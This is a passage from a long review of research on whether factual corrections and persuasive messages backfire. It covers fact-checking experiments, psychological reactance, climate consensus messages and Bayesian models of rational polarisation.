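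Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects on supporters and opponents, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. The exception was a tiny rise on the combined gun control scale, well within the margin of error. Only 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock calculated that chance would produce such a pattern less than once in a thousand times, but this is too confident because the same people answered both questions in each experiment, so the estimates are not independent. The results are still hard to reconcile with a general tendency to boomerang, although, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge, an average shift toward the evidence can include individuals who moved the other way.

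### Corrections chosen to provoke a backfire

Critics could reply that Guess and Coppock did not test corrections of politicians' statements, the kind of message that produced Nyhan and Reifler's backfires. Wood and Porter tested such corrections on a much larger scale than Nyhan and Reifler, correcting misleading statements by Democratic and Republican politicians on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. In an interview with the journalism institute Poynter (2016), they said they had expected to find backfires among both liberals and conservatives, and had picked the most controversial people and statements they could find during a presidential primary season.

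In one test, Wood and Porter answered Hillary Clinton's description of an "epidemic of gun violence" with figures showing that gun violence had fallen by half in twenty years. Critics objected that Clinton's statement was not literally false. Wood replied that he and Porter had separately tested corrections of literal claims, and that people responded to them the same way.

None of the 52 corrections triggered a backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections moved liberals significantly toward the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. Wood told Poynter that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other party, so their political loyalties still affected how far they moved.

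Iraq was the only issue that showed any sign of a backfire. An early draft, which covered 36 issues and 8,100 people, reported one on whether Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. The backfire disappeared when Wood and Porter replaced a convoluted question with a simpler one. Nyhan and Reifler had seen the same thing when they simplified their own statement in 2006. The wording seems a better explanation than Porter's suggestion that the war might have been unusually divisive, because the simpler question concerned the same war and produced no backfire. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter in an experiment that corrected a statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate whichever presidential candidate they supported.

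### Fact-checks outside the United States

Most of this evidence comes from Americans, whose politics are unusually divided. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, therefore ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Working with local fact-checking organisations, they tested 22 fact-checks in September and October 2020. Two of these, on the claims that salt water kills the coronavirus and that the world is cooling, were tested in all four countries. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by similar amounts in every country, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Wood told the engineering body IET, in *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study*, that there was no evidence of people becoming more entrenched. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct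 readers' false beliefs?* also reports no backfire among Chinese university students, although fact-checks failed to persuade some of them.

*Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fact-checks can backfire later, after people have half forgotten them. The researchers recruited 1,500 people in the United States, France and South Africa around the 2024 Paris Olympics. Half took part in a separate test of related claims. Before the Games, the others rated six social media posts, three of them false, and then saw a fact-check of each. One false post claimed that athletes had to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and another concerned the withdrawal of transgender athletes. About three weeks later, participants rated the same posts again along with six new ones. After excluding people who missed the second survey or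 failed an attention check, the researchers had 606 participants for the test of backfire.

Participants rated each post from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), so a higher score means less belief. False posts that they had already seen with a fact-check averaged 3.86, and new false posts averaged 3.79. The difference of 0.07 points is in the opposite direction from a backfire, but it is too small to distinguish from zero. (One passage in the paper calls it a backfire, but the interpretation in the discussion section is correct.) The 95% confidence interval includes an average backfire of at most 0.045 points.

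By the same figures, the fact-checks of false posts had left almost no lasting benefit. The clearest exception was the post about vaccination, which people who had seen it with a fact-check still believed less than people who had not. Fact-checks that confirmed true posts had much more durable effects. Participants rated the true posts 3.13 before they saw the fact-check and 2.20 three weeks later, and they rated new true posts 3.40. People also thought that about 56 in 100 of their fellow citizens would believe a false post they had seen with a fact-check, compared with 54 in 100 for a new false post. Fact-checking may therefore slightly raise people's estimates of how common a false belief is, even when it doesn't make them believe the claim themselves.

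### The effect of a hostile setting

Guess and Coppock also raised the objection that their participants read or watched the evidence calmly and alone, and that people might react differently when political opponents are insulting one another. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, tested this with articles on whether Barack Obama's health reform was slowing or speeding up the growth of health costs.

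In Kim's first experiment, with 1,514 people, Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the position of whichever article they had read. On average, the articles narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes to the reform by about 4 percentage points. Kim also varied the strength of the evidence, and weaker evidence, which leaves more room for argument, moved people less but still moved members of both parties in its direction.

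Kim's second experiment had 4,506 participants. Before reading, some wrote about what dissatisfied them about their own party, and others wrote about why they preferred their party and disliked the other. Some of the articles contained insults, including one that called Republicans in Washington "idiotic". When people had thought about their own party's faults and read a polite article, unwelcome evidence moved their attitudes by about 6 points and welcome evidence by about 4. In the hostile conditions, unwelcome evidence moved them by only 3 points and welcome evidence by 7, and reading the same facts widened the gap between the parties by about 5 points.

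This experiment is the best evidence that motivated reasoning can interfere with parallel updating, because participants were randomly assigned to the task that made them feel hostile. It also shows that hostility can polarise people without producing a boomerang, since partisans still moved slightly toward the unwelcome evidence on average. Hostility reduced movement most among Republicans who read a polite article in favour of the reform. Those who had first written about disliking the Democrats did not move at all, whereas those who had written about their own party's faults moved by 6 points.

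### Small effects, unequal effects and fading

People who update in parallel still disagree afterwards. They can also accept the same fact and draw different conclusions from it, for instance by blaming bad economic figures on the other party. Wood and Porter found that policy preferences stayed the same after their corrections, even where factual beliefs had changed.

The evidence is weaker for Coppock's claim that people move by "about the same amount" than for his claim that they move in the same direction. The minimum wage results above already depart from the first claim. *Combatting rumors around the French election* reports that fact-checking articles reduced belief in false rumours more among left-leaning French participants than among right-leaning ones, although the articles were not politically balanced. In an experiment by Kossowska and colleagues, described in ISSEP's *Facts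 Won't Save Us*, people in the middle of the ideological scale changed their beliefs more than people toward either end. Strong commitment may therefore make people change their beliefs less, as the entrenchment theorists say, without moving them away from the evidence.

The effects are also small. Coppock puts the usual effect of an opinion article, video or summary of a scientific finding at about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and between a third and a half of it remains ten days later. Kim found that most effects had disappeared after 80 days, and that people forgot evidence for their own side as readily as evidence against it. Selective memory therefore can't easily explain a lasting divide between the parties.

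The psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 74 research reports in *A Meta-Analysis of Correction Effects in Science-Relevant Misinformation* (2023). Corrections reduced belief in false claims about science by 0.19 standard deviations on average, but the confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.43, so the true average could be zero. Corrections worked better when they were detailed and when the issue was not politically polarised. These results are much less encouraging than Wood and Porter's about whether corrections work, but even the bottom of the interval would mean only a very small average backfire.

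In *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022), Nyhan, Porter and Wood randomly varied what Americans read about climate change across several surveys. Reading science coverage immediately made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, including among Republicans and people who rejected human-caused climate change. Both effects faded, and reading sceptical opinion articles afterwards could cancel them.

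### Why misperceptions last

These results helped change the argument of Nyhan, one of the founders of backfire research. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he writes that later work, including his own with Reifler, suggests that backfires are "extremely rare in practice". He points out that journalists turned the pair's 2010 finding into a general claim that facts don't matter. Nyhan still thinks that people resist unwelcome facts to some degree, but he rejects the idea that corrections make false beliefs last by strengthening them.

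False beliefs can persist for years. In a 2015 poll, twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction there. Nyhan's main explanations for this persistence are that the effects of corrections fade, that trusted politicians and media keep repeating the false claim, and that corrections rarely reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, among Americans who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check.

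Obama's birth certificate illustrates the first two explanations. When Obama released the full document in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed that he was born in the United States rose at once, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Comparing only the polls from before the release and from 2012 would make it look as if the certificate had no effect. The polls can't establish why the effect faded, because there was no control group that never saw the certificate or never heard the rumour again. But forgetting and repetition both have experimental support, and neither requires anyone to have moved away from the evidence.

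If Nyhan is right, avoiding backfire is the wrong priority. He recommends putting more pressure on politicians who spread false claims and finding credible speakers inside the groups that believe them. In one field experiment he cites, researchers reminded state legislators that fact-checkers could damage their reputations, and those legislators were then less likely to make claims that fact-checkers or others publicly questioned.

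## The case that felt pressure causes the reversal

In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people believe they are free to do certain things and hold certain opinions, and that when someone threatens one of those freedoms, they want to restore it. He called this motivation reactance. It offers an explanation of reversals that does not depend on identity. If a leaflet tells a reader that she must accept its conclusion, she can restore her freedom by rejecting it.

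In this account, the reversal is caused by how the message is delivered, whereas in worldview backfire it is caused by the message's conclusion. If worldview is the cause, a conservative whose identity depends on doubting climate change would resist evidence of warming however politely a scientist presents it. If felt pressure is the cause, a reader who resents orders would accept the same evidence from someone who leaves the decision to her. This difference matters in practice because a communicator can change the wording of a message but not the facts.

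### From a threat to a reversal

Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide the process into four steps. First, a person must have a freedom, which means knowing that an option exists and feeling able to take it. Second, something must threaten that freedom. A ban removes it, but persuasion can also threaten it, especially if the wording is forceful or the intention to persuade is obvious. Even a favour can be a threat if it puts pressure on someone to return it. Third, the person experiences reactance, which is stronger when the threat is more severe. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom.

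A boomerang is only one way people try to restore a freedom they feel is threatened. They may do what the message forbids or adopt the opinion it attacks, but they may also encourage others to do so, or think less of whoever made the threat. A patient who is angry at a bossy dentist may therefore still floss.

Zhao describes a 1992 experiment that produced a large reversal. Female students read about two men and chose the more attractive one. Of the women who received no recommendation, 56% chose the first man, compared with 14% of those who read that he was superior and that they had no choice but to pick him. Zhao points out that a boomerang is easier to find with an either-or choice than with a continuous scale, because participants choosing between two options cannot register a small change.

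Reactance theory also predicts that people who already agree with a message are the ones who will reverse. They can show their independence only by moving away, whereas people who disagree are already exercising their freedom to disagree and can restore it by keeping their position. In a 1970 experiment by Stephen Worchel and Brehm, only participants who had initially agreed with a speaker moved in the opposite direction. Worldview backfire instead predicts reversals among opponents. Reactance therefore does not easily explain why Republicans moved further against climate policy in Hart and Nisbet's experiment, since most of those who objected to the policy could have resisted the message without changing their position.

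### Anger and objections

Brehm thought that reactance could not be measured directly, so early researchers inferred it from its effects. This made the explanation circular, because the only evidence of reactance was the movement away from the message that reactance was supposed to explain.

In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four models of reactance: anger alone, negative thoughts alone, anger and negative thoughts with separate effects, and a mixture of the two that acts as a single process. They tested the models in two parallel studies, one using messages that urged students to floss and the other using messages that urged them to drink less. The mixture, now called the intertwined model, fitted best. A combined index of anger and negative thoughts fully mediated the effect of threatening wording on attitudes and intentions, meaning that the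 wording had no further detectable effect once they accounted for the index.

Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants supported the intertwined model and a sequence in which people first perceive a threat to their freedom, then respond with anger and objections. The perception of threat matters because forceful wording is not always threatening. For example, a patient may welcome a surgeon's "you must" in an emergency.

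The evidence that forceful wording causes anger is stronger than the evidence that anger causes the reversal. Researchers can randomly assign forceful or mild wording, so they know that the wording caused any difference in anger between the groups, but they don't randomly assign anger. A student who enjoys drinking may become angry at a message about alcohol and refuse to drink less without the anger having caused the refusal.

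People also differ in how easily they feel pressure, a tendency called trait reactance. The most common questionnaire for it includes statements such as "I find contradicting others stimulating". Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people who scored high on trait reactance. Some psychologists doubt that such questionnaires measure a distinct trait, because their scores predict little and may partly reflect general bad temper. Reactance also depends on circumstances. In a 2021 study by Rosenberg and Siegel, a controlling message provoked more reactance than a supportive one among people who felt safe and certain beforehand, but not among people who felt uncertain.

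### How much persuasion forceful wording costs

Feeling pressured, being persuaded less and moving away from the message's position are separate findings, and each requires a different comparison. Suppose people who read no message about flossing rate their intention to floss at 5.0 out of 10 on average. Those who read "you might consider flossing" average 5.8, and those who read "you must floss" average 5.3 and report more anger. The forceful message made people feel pressured and persuaded them less than the mild one, but it still raised their intention to floss, whereas a boomerang would require an average below 5.0.

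The standard experiment on reactance compares a forceful message with a mild one, so it can establish only the first two findings. This weakens some of the best-known evidence. In a 1991 experiment, for example, students who read a forceful message against drinking drank more than those who read a mild one. Without a group that read no message, the difference could mean that the mild message reduced drinking and the forceful one did not.

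*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses by Li and Shi, combines 33 studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, forceful wording had a correlation of 0.21 with anger and 0.17 with negative thoughts. Anger and negative thoughts were negatively correlated with persuasion (−0.23 and −0.18). Whether a message described the gains from acting or the losses from not acting made no significant difference to reactance.

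These figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion forceful wording costs:

- Through anger: 0.21 × −0.23 ≈ −0.05
- Through negative thoughts: 0.17 × −0.18 ≈ −0.03

For two groups of equal size, a small correlation r corresponds to a difference of about 2r standard deviations. Forceful wording would then reduce persuasion by about 0.10 standard deviations through anger alone. Adding the path through negative thoughts raises the reduction to about 0.16, although this counts some of the effect twice because anger and negative thoughts are correlated. A reduction of that size would cancel the usual persuasive effect that Coppock reports, but it would leave the average reader at most slightly less persuaded than someone who had read nothing. The calculation assumes that anger and negative thoughts cause people to reject messages, so the true reduction could well be smaller.

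Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found that results generally agreed with the theory but varied widely between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion in this meta-analysis was fairly weak. Messages that combined more threatening features, such as commands and exclamation marks, did not provoke a stronger reaction than messages with fewer, so deleting every "must" may help little.

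Pictures can create pressure too. In two experiments with about 250 people each, *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) varied the images in appeals to protect the environment, for instance by replacing a happy face with an angry one. These changes made people feel more threatened and made the appeals less persuasive. Conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version, but the changes in imagery did not affect them more than they affected liberals.

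### Insults and weak arguments

A forceful message often has other faults, such as insulting the reader or giving poor reasons, that could put people off without threatening their freedom. Researchers have therefore varied these features separately.

*The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* (Kim, Levine and Allen, 2017) compared messages that threatened readers' freedom, insulted them or gave poor arguments. All three provoked the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts, in which anger was stronger. But only the insult produced a boomerang, while the other two produced resistance.

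This result complicates the theory in two ways. First, the measure that researchers use for reactance also rises when an argument is bad or a writer is rude, so a high score does not show that readers felt a loss of freedom. Second, the message that threatened readers' freedom, which best represents Brehm's idea, did not cause the reversal. The experiment still supports the broader claim that the same evidence can do better or worse depending on how someone presents it, because an insult is part of the presentation. But insults don't always reverse opinions, since the insulting articles in Kim's experiment on health reform produced no boomerang on average.

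Zhao's 2017 dissertation varied the quality of the arguments separately from how threatening the language was. Its 458 participants read messages about the legal age for drinking or marriage, except for control groups, which read none. The messages argued for or against a change in policy, in threatening or mild language, with either strong arguments (logic, statistics and credible evidence) or weak ones (anecdotes or faulty reasoning).

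Among people who disagreed with the message, weak arguments produced a boomerang in both belief and attitude compared with the control group. People with strong prior beliefs also moved away. The weak arguments worked mainly by leading readers to think of counterarguments, and anger mattered less. (Whether a feeble argument can also give someone a good reason to doubt its conclusion is a separate question.)

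Reactance theory predicts that threatening language will cause reversals among people who agree with the message, but Zhao found that it did not. People with high trait reactance did become angrier, and this anger predicted a boomerang in belief. The theory therefore has some support as a description of people who are quick to resent advice.

Zhao's results fit Lodge and Taber's account of counterarguing better than they fit Brehm's theory, but the evidence is still thin. Zhao divided 458 people among 16 kinds of message and two control groups, which left about 25 in each, and could not randomly assign people to agree or disagree. Other experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether poor arguments cause reactance. Rains and Turner found in 2007 that the quality of arguments for banning alcohol had no significant effect on reactance, and suggested that people who already feel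 a threat may pay little attention to the arguments.

### The dispute over the climate consensus

The most prominent dispute about reactance in science communication concerns the message "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening." It contains no command. It is a consensus message, which states how large a share of scientists accept a claim. Many people underestimate this share, and the message's supporters want to correct that. In a 2020 survey, only about 20% of Americans knew that more than 90% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. According to the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed, correcting this estimate makes people more likely to accept climate change themselves, then to worry about it and support action.

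The communication researchers Yanni Ma, Graham Dixon and Jay Hmielowski reported in *Psychological Reactance From Reading Basic Facts on Climate Change* (2019) that the message caused reactance among people who doubted that climate change exists, particularly Republicans, but not among participants as a whole. They also found that this reactance reduced support for climate policy among Republican and independent sceptics.

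This last result is an indirect effect, so it does not show that the message reduced support overall. Suppose the message raises a sceptic's anger by 0.5 points, and each point of anger goes with 0.4 points less support for policy. The indirect effect through anger is 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2. If the message also informs the reader, and this raises support by 0.3 points, the total effect is +0.1, and the reader becomes more supportive despite feeling pressured. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, note that the total effect in the 2019 experiment is unknown.

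Van der Linden, Maibach and Leiserowitz (2019), in *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance*, tried to repeat the finding with 6,301 American adults. They found no reactance among Republicans, conservatives or people who dismissed climate change. Doubters were more likely to call the 97% message manipulative whether or not they were in the group that received it, so their suspicion seems to have existed before the experiment. The same may be true of the conservatives who felt more threatened by environmental appeals regardless of the pictures.

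Sol Hart, who worked on the farmers experiment, and Sedona Chinn tried to settle the dispute in 2021 using procedures and measures from both sides. People who saw a consensus message reported more reactance than people who saw no message, and the difference came mainly from Republicans. Chinn and Hart warned that such messages "may inadvertently calcify positions against climate action".

Van der Linden, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Do Climate Change Consensus Messages Cause Reactance?*, replied that the differences between the parties were small and that reactance matters only if it changes what people end up thinking. They have the stronger argument on the second point, because Chinn and Hart's experiment on reactance did not report whether Republicans' climate attitudes had worsened, so it could not show that anyone's position had hardened.

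In a related argument, Chinn and Hart suggested that consensus messages might get good results because people are asked for their views beforehand. *The Effects of Consensus Messages and the Importance of a Pre-Test*, a reply, argues that their data offered no convincing evidence for this but showed positive indirect effects on climate beliefs and support for action, especially among conservatives.

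Rode and colleagues looked directly at where people ended up. They combined 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants, all of which compared a consensus message with a control group that received no climate message. The outcomes were attitudes in a broad sense, including belief in climate change, worry and support for policy. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the consensus messages:

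| Political group | Consensus messages | Other climate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 0.06 (−0.003 to 0.13) | 0.08 |
| Moderates | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.14) | 0.09 |
| Liberals | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.16) | 0.08 |

The effects are small, but none is negative. The gap between liberals and conservatives was not statistically significant, although 20 experiments are too few to rule out a modest gap. Consensus messages also worked about as well among conservatives as other climate messages did. Rode and colleagues conclude that conservatives may feel some reactance and resist the message, but they find no sign of a backfire.

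The paper also estimates the range of effects that a new experiment might find. For conservatives it runs from −0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, so a very small reversal is possible in some settings. The experiments all date from 2019 or earlier, and an average does not rule out a boomerang among the most hostile sceptics.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) extended this research beyond the United States. Participants read the usual consensus message, a version adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, or neither. The usual message corrected people's estimates of the consensus by about half a standard deviation. It strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" had no further benefit. Both messages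 corrected estimates more among right-leaning people and those who trusted climate scientists less, partly because their estimates were further from the true figure to begin with. Reactance theorists who worry about sceptical audiences would have expected these groups to correct their estimates less.

*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses the data from the 6,301 Americans and the 27 countries. It presents evidence that the large change in estimates came from correcting a real misperception, and not merely from people repeating a number they had just read or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People's agreement with scientists changed much less than their estimates of what scientists think.

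American conservatives tend to favour nuclear power, while liberals are more doubtful. In an experiment published in 2026, 1,634 Americans guessed how many scientists, Democrats or Republicans supported expanding it, read the actual figure and guessed again. Estimates rose by about nine points more among those who read that 65% of scientists were in favour than among the other participants. The researchers reported that this rise was associated with lower trust in science and less favourable views of nuclear power. They also reported that people who read about their own party lowered their estimates, and compared this to a backfire.

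The second result may show only that people believed what they read. In a 2022 Gallup poll, only 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy, so a Democrat who had guessed 50% should have lowered the estimate after learning the true figure. The first result is hard to interpret because another analysis in the same study linked higher estimates with more trust and more favourable views. Everyone in the experiment read a figure, and the researchers measured attitudes only afterwards, so they could not tell whether the message had made anyone's view of nuclear power less favourable.

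## The case that moving away can be rational

Theories of motivated reasoning and reactance treat moving away from the evidence as a fault, but some philosophers and psychologists who model belief mathematically argue that it can be rational. They call people rational if they combine what they already believe with new information according to the rules of probability. Such people can still end up further from the truth. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the health ministry lies about vaccines can reason faultlessly from that belief to a false conclusion.

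### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A person who gives a claim a probability of 0.60 gives it odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Belief should rise if the ratio is above 1, fall if it is below 1 and stay the same if it is 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, so odds of 1.5 become 1.5/2.5 = 0.60.

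Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio must move in the same direction, as in parallel updating, whatever their starting beliefs. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about what the evidence means. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White, and Bob thinks Jones is. Alice therefore becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player and Bob becomes less confident, though neither has reasoned badly.

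### Denials from a distrusted source

Suppose a resident thinks it 60% likely that a factory has polluted the local river, and the company then denies it. An honest company would deny it with probability 0.1 if there was pollution, because it might not have noticed, and 0.9 if there was none. A company that covers things up would deny it with probability 0.8 if there was pollution. If there was none, it would deny it with probability only 0.3, because a company with nothing to hide may not bother to issue a statement. (All these figures are invented.)

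If the resident thinks there is a 20% chance that the company is honest, the two probabilities of a denial are:

- If there was pollution: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66
- If there was no pollution: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The likelihood ratio is 0.66/0.42, or about 1.57. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 2.36, and the resident now thinks pollution about 70% likely. The table shows how the result depends on trust:

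| Trust in the company | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Belief in pollution after the denial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.67 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 38% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The turning point is at about 38% trust, whatever the resident believed beforehand. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a dishonest company denies pollution more often when there is some. If a dishonest company had a 0.8 probability of denying pollution whether or not there was any, its denial would carry no information. A resident who completely distrusted the company would then keep a belief of 0.60, and even a little trust would lower it.

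This qualifies Nyhan and Reifler's argument that conservatives who distrusted the news media should have ignored the correction about Iraq's weapons. Ignoring a source is rational if its statements have no connection with the truth, but moving away from what it says requires the much stronger suspicion that it is more likely to deny a true claim than a false one.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested whether suspicion can reverse a correction. They tried to replicate a 2021 study by the psychologists Autry and Duarte, in which students read a story that denied a detail nobody had mentioned, such as that a car was blue. These students relied on the false detail more than students who had read neither the detail nor the denial. But the result came from a single story, and the effect was not statistically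 significant in a second experiment with more stories. Prike and colleagues suspected that the denials were simply odd. A writer who says a table was "not square" seems to have a reason for mentioning it, so readers may infer that somebody had grounds to think it was square.

Their first two experiments used denials that readers did not find odd, and neither produced a backfire. In the third, 276 people read four news reports, two of which contained a denial. The researchers had chosen two stories in which a separate group of raters doubted the denial. One included a city spokesperson's denial that the cost of a stadium had caused a budget deficit, and the other a denial that a footballer had missed a match because of a failed drug test. The denials in the other two stories, about a house fire and a car crash, aroused much less suspicion.

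When participants answered in their own words, the suspicious denials made them rely more on the denied explanation. One participant wrote that officials had ruled out the sports arena, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". But on rating scales, the suspicious denials had no detectable effect, while the less suspicious ones reduced belief by about half a standard deviation.

The rating scales deserve more weight than the written answers. People who have never read about a stadium will rarely mention one, so written answers start near zero and have little room to fall. The stories also differed in ways other than how suspicious the denials were. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that suspicion can cancel the benefit of a correction, but only weak evidence that suspicion can make a correction backfire. The raters' average suspicion was only 6.2 out of 10, and Prike and colleagues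 think a notoriously untrustworthy source might produce a backfire more reliably.

### Weak arguments

A weak argument can also be evidence against its own conclusion, even when nobody suspects a lie. Suppose the company's lawyer argues to the resident that the river is clean but says only that the factory has won a prize for its gardens. A lawyer with clean test results would probably have produced them. If the probability of hearing only a weak argument is 0.7 when the river is polluted and 0.4 when it is clean, the likelihood ratio is 1.75, and the resident's belief in pollution rises from 0.60 to about 0.72.

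Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested this reasoning with 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read an invented application from James, who wanted to study mathematics, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They then read a reference describing James as "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Ratings fell when his mathematics teacher had written it, but did not change reliably when it came from a tutor who met James once a term. When the teacher had first praised his mathematical ability, the same remark raised his rating. These results are consistent with students noticing what a well-informed referee left out.

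The researchers also asked students how likely the referee was to leave out James's mathematical ability if James was good at mathematics, and if he was not. Predictions calculated from these answers with Bayes' rule correlated at 0.43 with the students' actual ratings, which is impressive for a calculation with no adjustable parameters. But 58 of the 62 students gave answers implying that the omission should count against James. These included most of the students who had read the tutor's reference, yet that group's ratings did not reliably fall. The answers were therefore poor at predicting who would react.

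In 2011 the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported what they called the weak evidence effect. Brown University (2011) describes one of their questions, which asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for buyers of such cars gave lower estimates than people who had not. Yet others who saw the tax credit on its own rated it as evidence in favour. Fernbach and colleagues thought that a weak cause distracts people from stronger ones, such as fuel prices, which would make the effect a mistake. But a reader could also reasonably assume that the writer had chosen the best available evidence, and so lower their estimate because that evidence was weak.

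*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses a game that separates these explanations better. Two contestants can see five sticks, each from 1 to 9 inches long, that a judge cannot see. One wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each shows the judge one stick. A 6-inch stick from the first contestant looks like mild evidence that the average is above 5 inches. But if it is the longest of the five, the others probably average about 3.5 inches and the whole set about 4.

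Of the 723 participants, two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people acted as judge and saw a weak one, their average belief in the contestant's case was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other third averaged 50.1. The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so careful reasoners may have been more likely both to expect the strongest stick and to draw the inference. Even so, the result is good evidence that people can move away from a message without having an identity to protect or feeling pressured.

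The same inference may help explain why weak arguments produced a boomerang effect in Zhao's experiment, though Zhao did not establish whether readers thought the writer should have had a better case.

### How the same evidence can divide people

Jern and colleagues worked out when two people with opposed views can both become more certain after seeing the same evidence. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and both people agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about.

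One of their examples may explain the result of the 1979 death penalty study, in which students read one study on each side. Suppose that 90% of studies reach the right conclusion when most experts hold the correct view, but only 50% do when most experts are wrong, because their biases distort the research. Alice is 80% sure that executions deter murder, and Bob is 80% sure that they do not. Each is also 80% sure that most experts hold the opposite view.

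Two conflicting studies are more likely if the experts are wrong. The probability of getting the two results in a given order is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. Alice and Bob therefore both conclude that the experts are probably wrong. Each thinks the experts are on the other side, so Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, and Bob's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

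The model predicts that an unfavourable study will always weaken belief in deterrence, but supporters of the death penalty who read that study second became slightly more confident after it. Jern and colleagues note that the 1979 paper did not report how much answers varied, so the increase may be due to chance. There may also be less polarisation to explain than they assumed, since Guess and Coppock found none when they compared randomly assigned groups.

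Their explanation of Batson's 1975 experiment is less convincing. They suggest that devout Christians expect attacks on their faith, so a report that scholars had disproved the New Testament fits what they already believe. This would explain believers who saw the report as an attack. But the believers whose faith grew stronger were those who accepted the report as true, and the model doesn't explain their reaction.

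Jern and colleagues claim only that the earlier experiments cannot rule out such explanations. To test whether people reason this way, they told 417 people how common four invented diseases were, with two diseases in each of two classes. Participants judged which class a patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result named a common disease and the other a rare one, so Bayes' rule implied that participants should discount the rare disease and become more certain of their first judgement. Among people prompted to consider which test was right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a condition where the results should have made no difference. Without the prompt, the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain. The logic of the situation therefore influenced people's judgements, but many did not follow it.

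### Distrust of climate scientists

*Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) applied this kind of model to 325 Americans and 400 Australians. Some participants read a version of the 97% consensus message. The study used support for free markets as a proxy for political outlook. Across both countries, people who read the message estimated the consensus at 91% on average, compared with 57% among those who did not.

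Australians who supported free markets moved further toward accepting human-caused warming than other Australians did. Americans with the strongest support for free markets moved away from accepting it, and their trust in climate scientists fell. Such a fall in trust can be rational. In the factory example, the denial lowers the resident's trust in the company from 20% to about 15%, because the resident already suspected pollution.

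The researchers then adjusted their model until it matched the data. In the fitted model, Americans who rejected human-caused warming and distrusted scientists gave a probability of 0.84 that scientists would agree on it anyway, compared with 0.48 for Australians with the same views. Cook and Lewandowsky interpret the American figure as an expectation that scientists would fabricate a consensus.

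That expectation cannot explain a reversal by itself, because someone who thinks scientists would claim a consensus whatever the truth should ignore the claim. Belief falls in the American model because the model also represents distrustful people as believing there is less than a 5% chance that scientists would agree if humans were causing warming. It is hard to see why anybody would expect scientists to agree on a false theory but not on a true one. The researchers did not ask participants about either probability, so these figures may reflect how the model fits the data rather than anything people believed.

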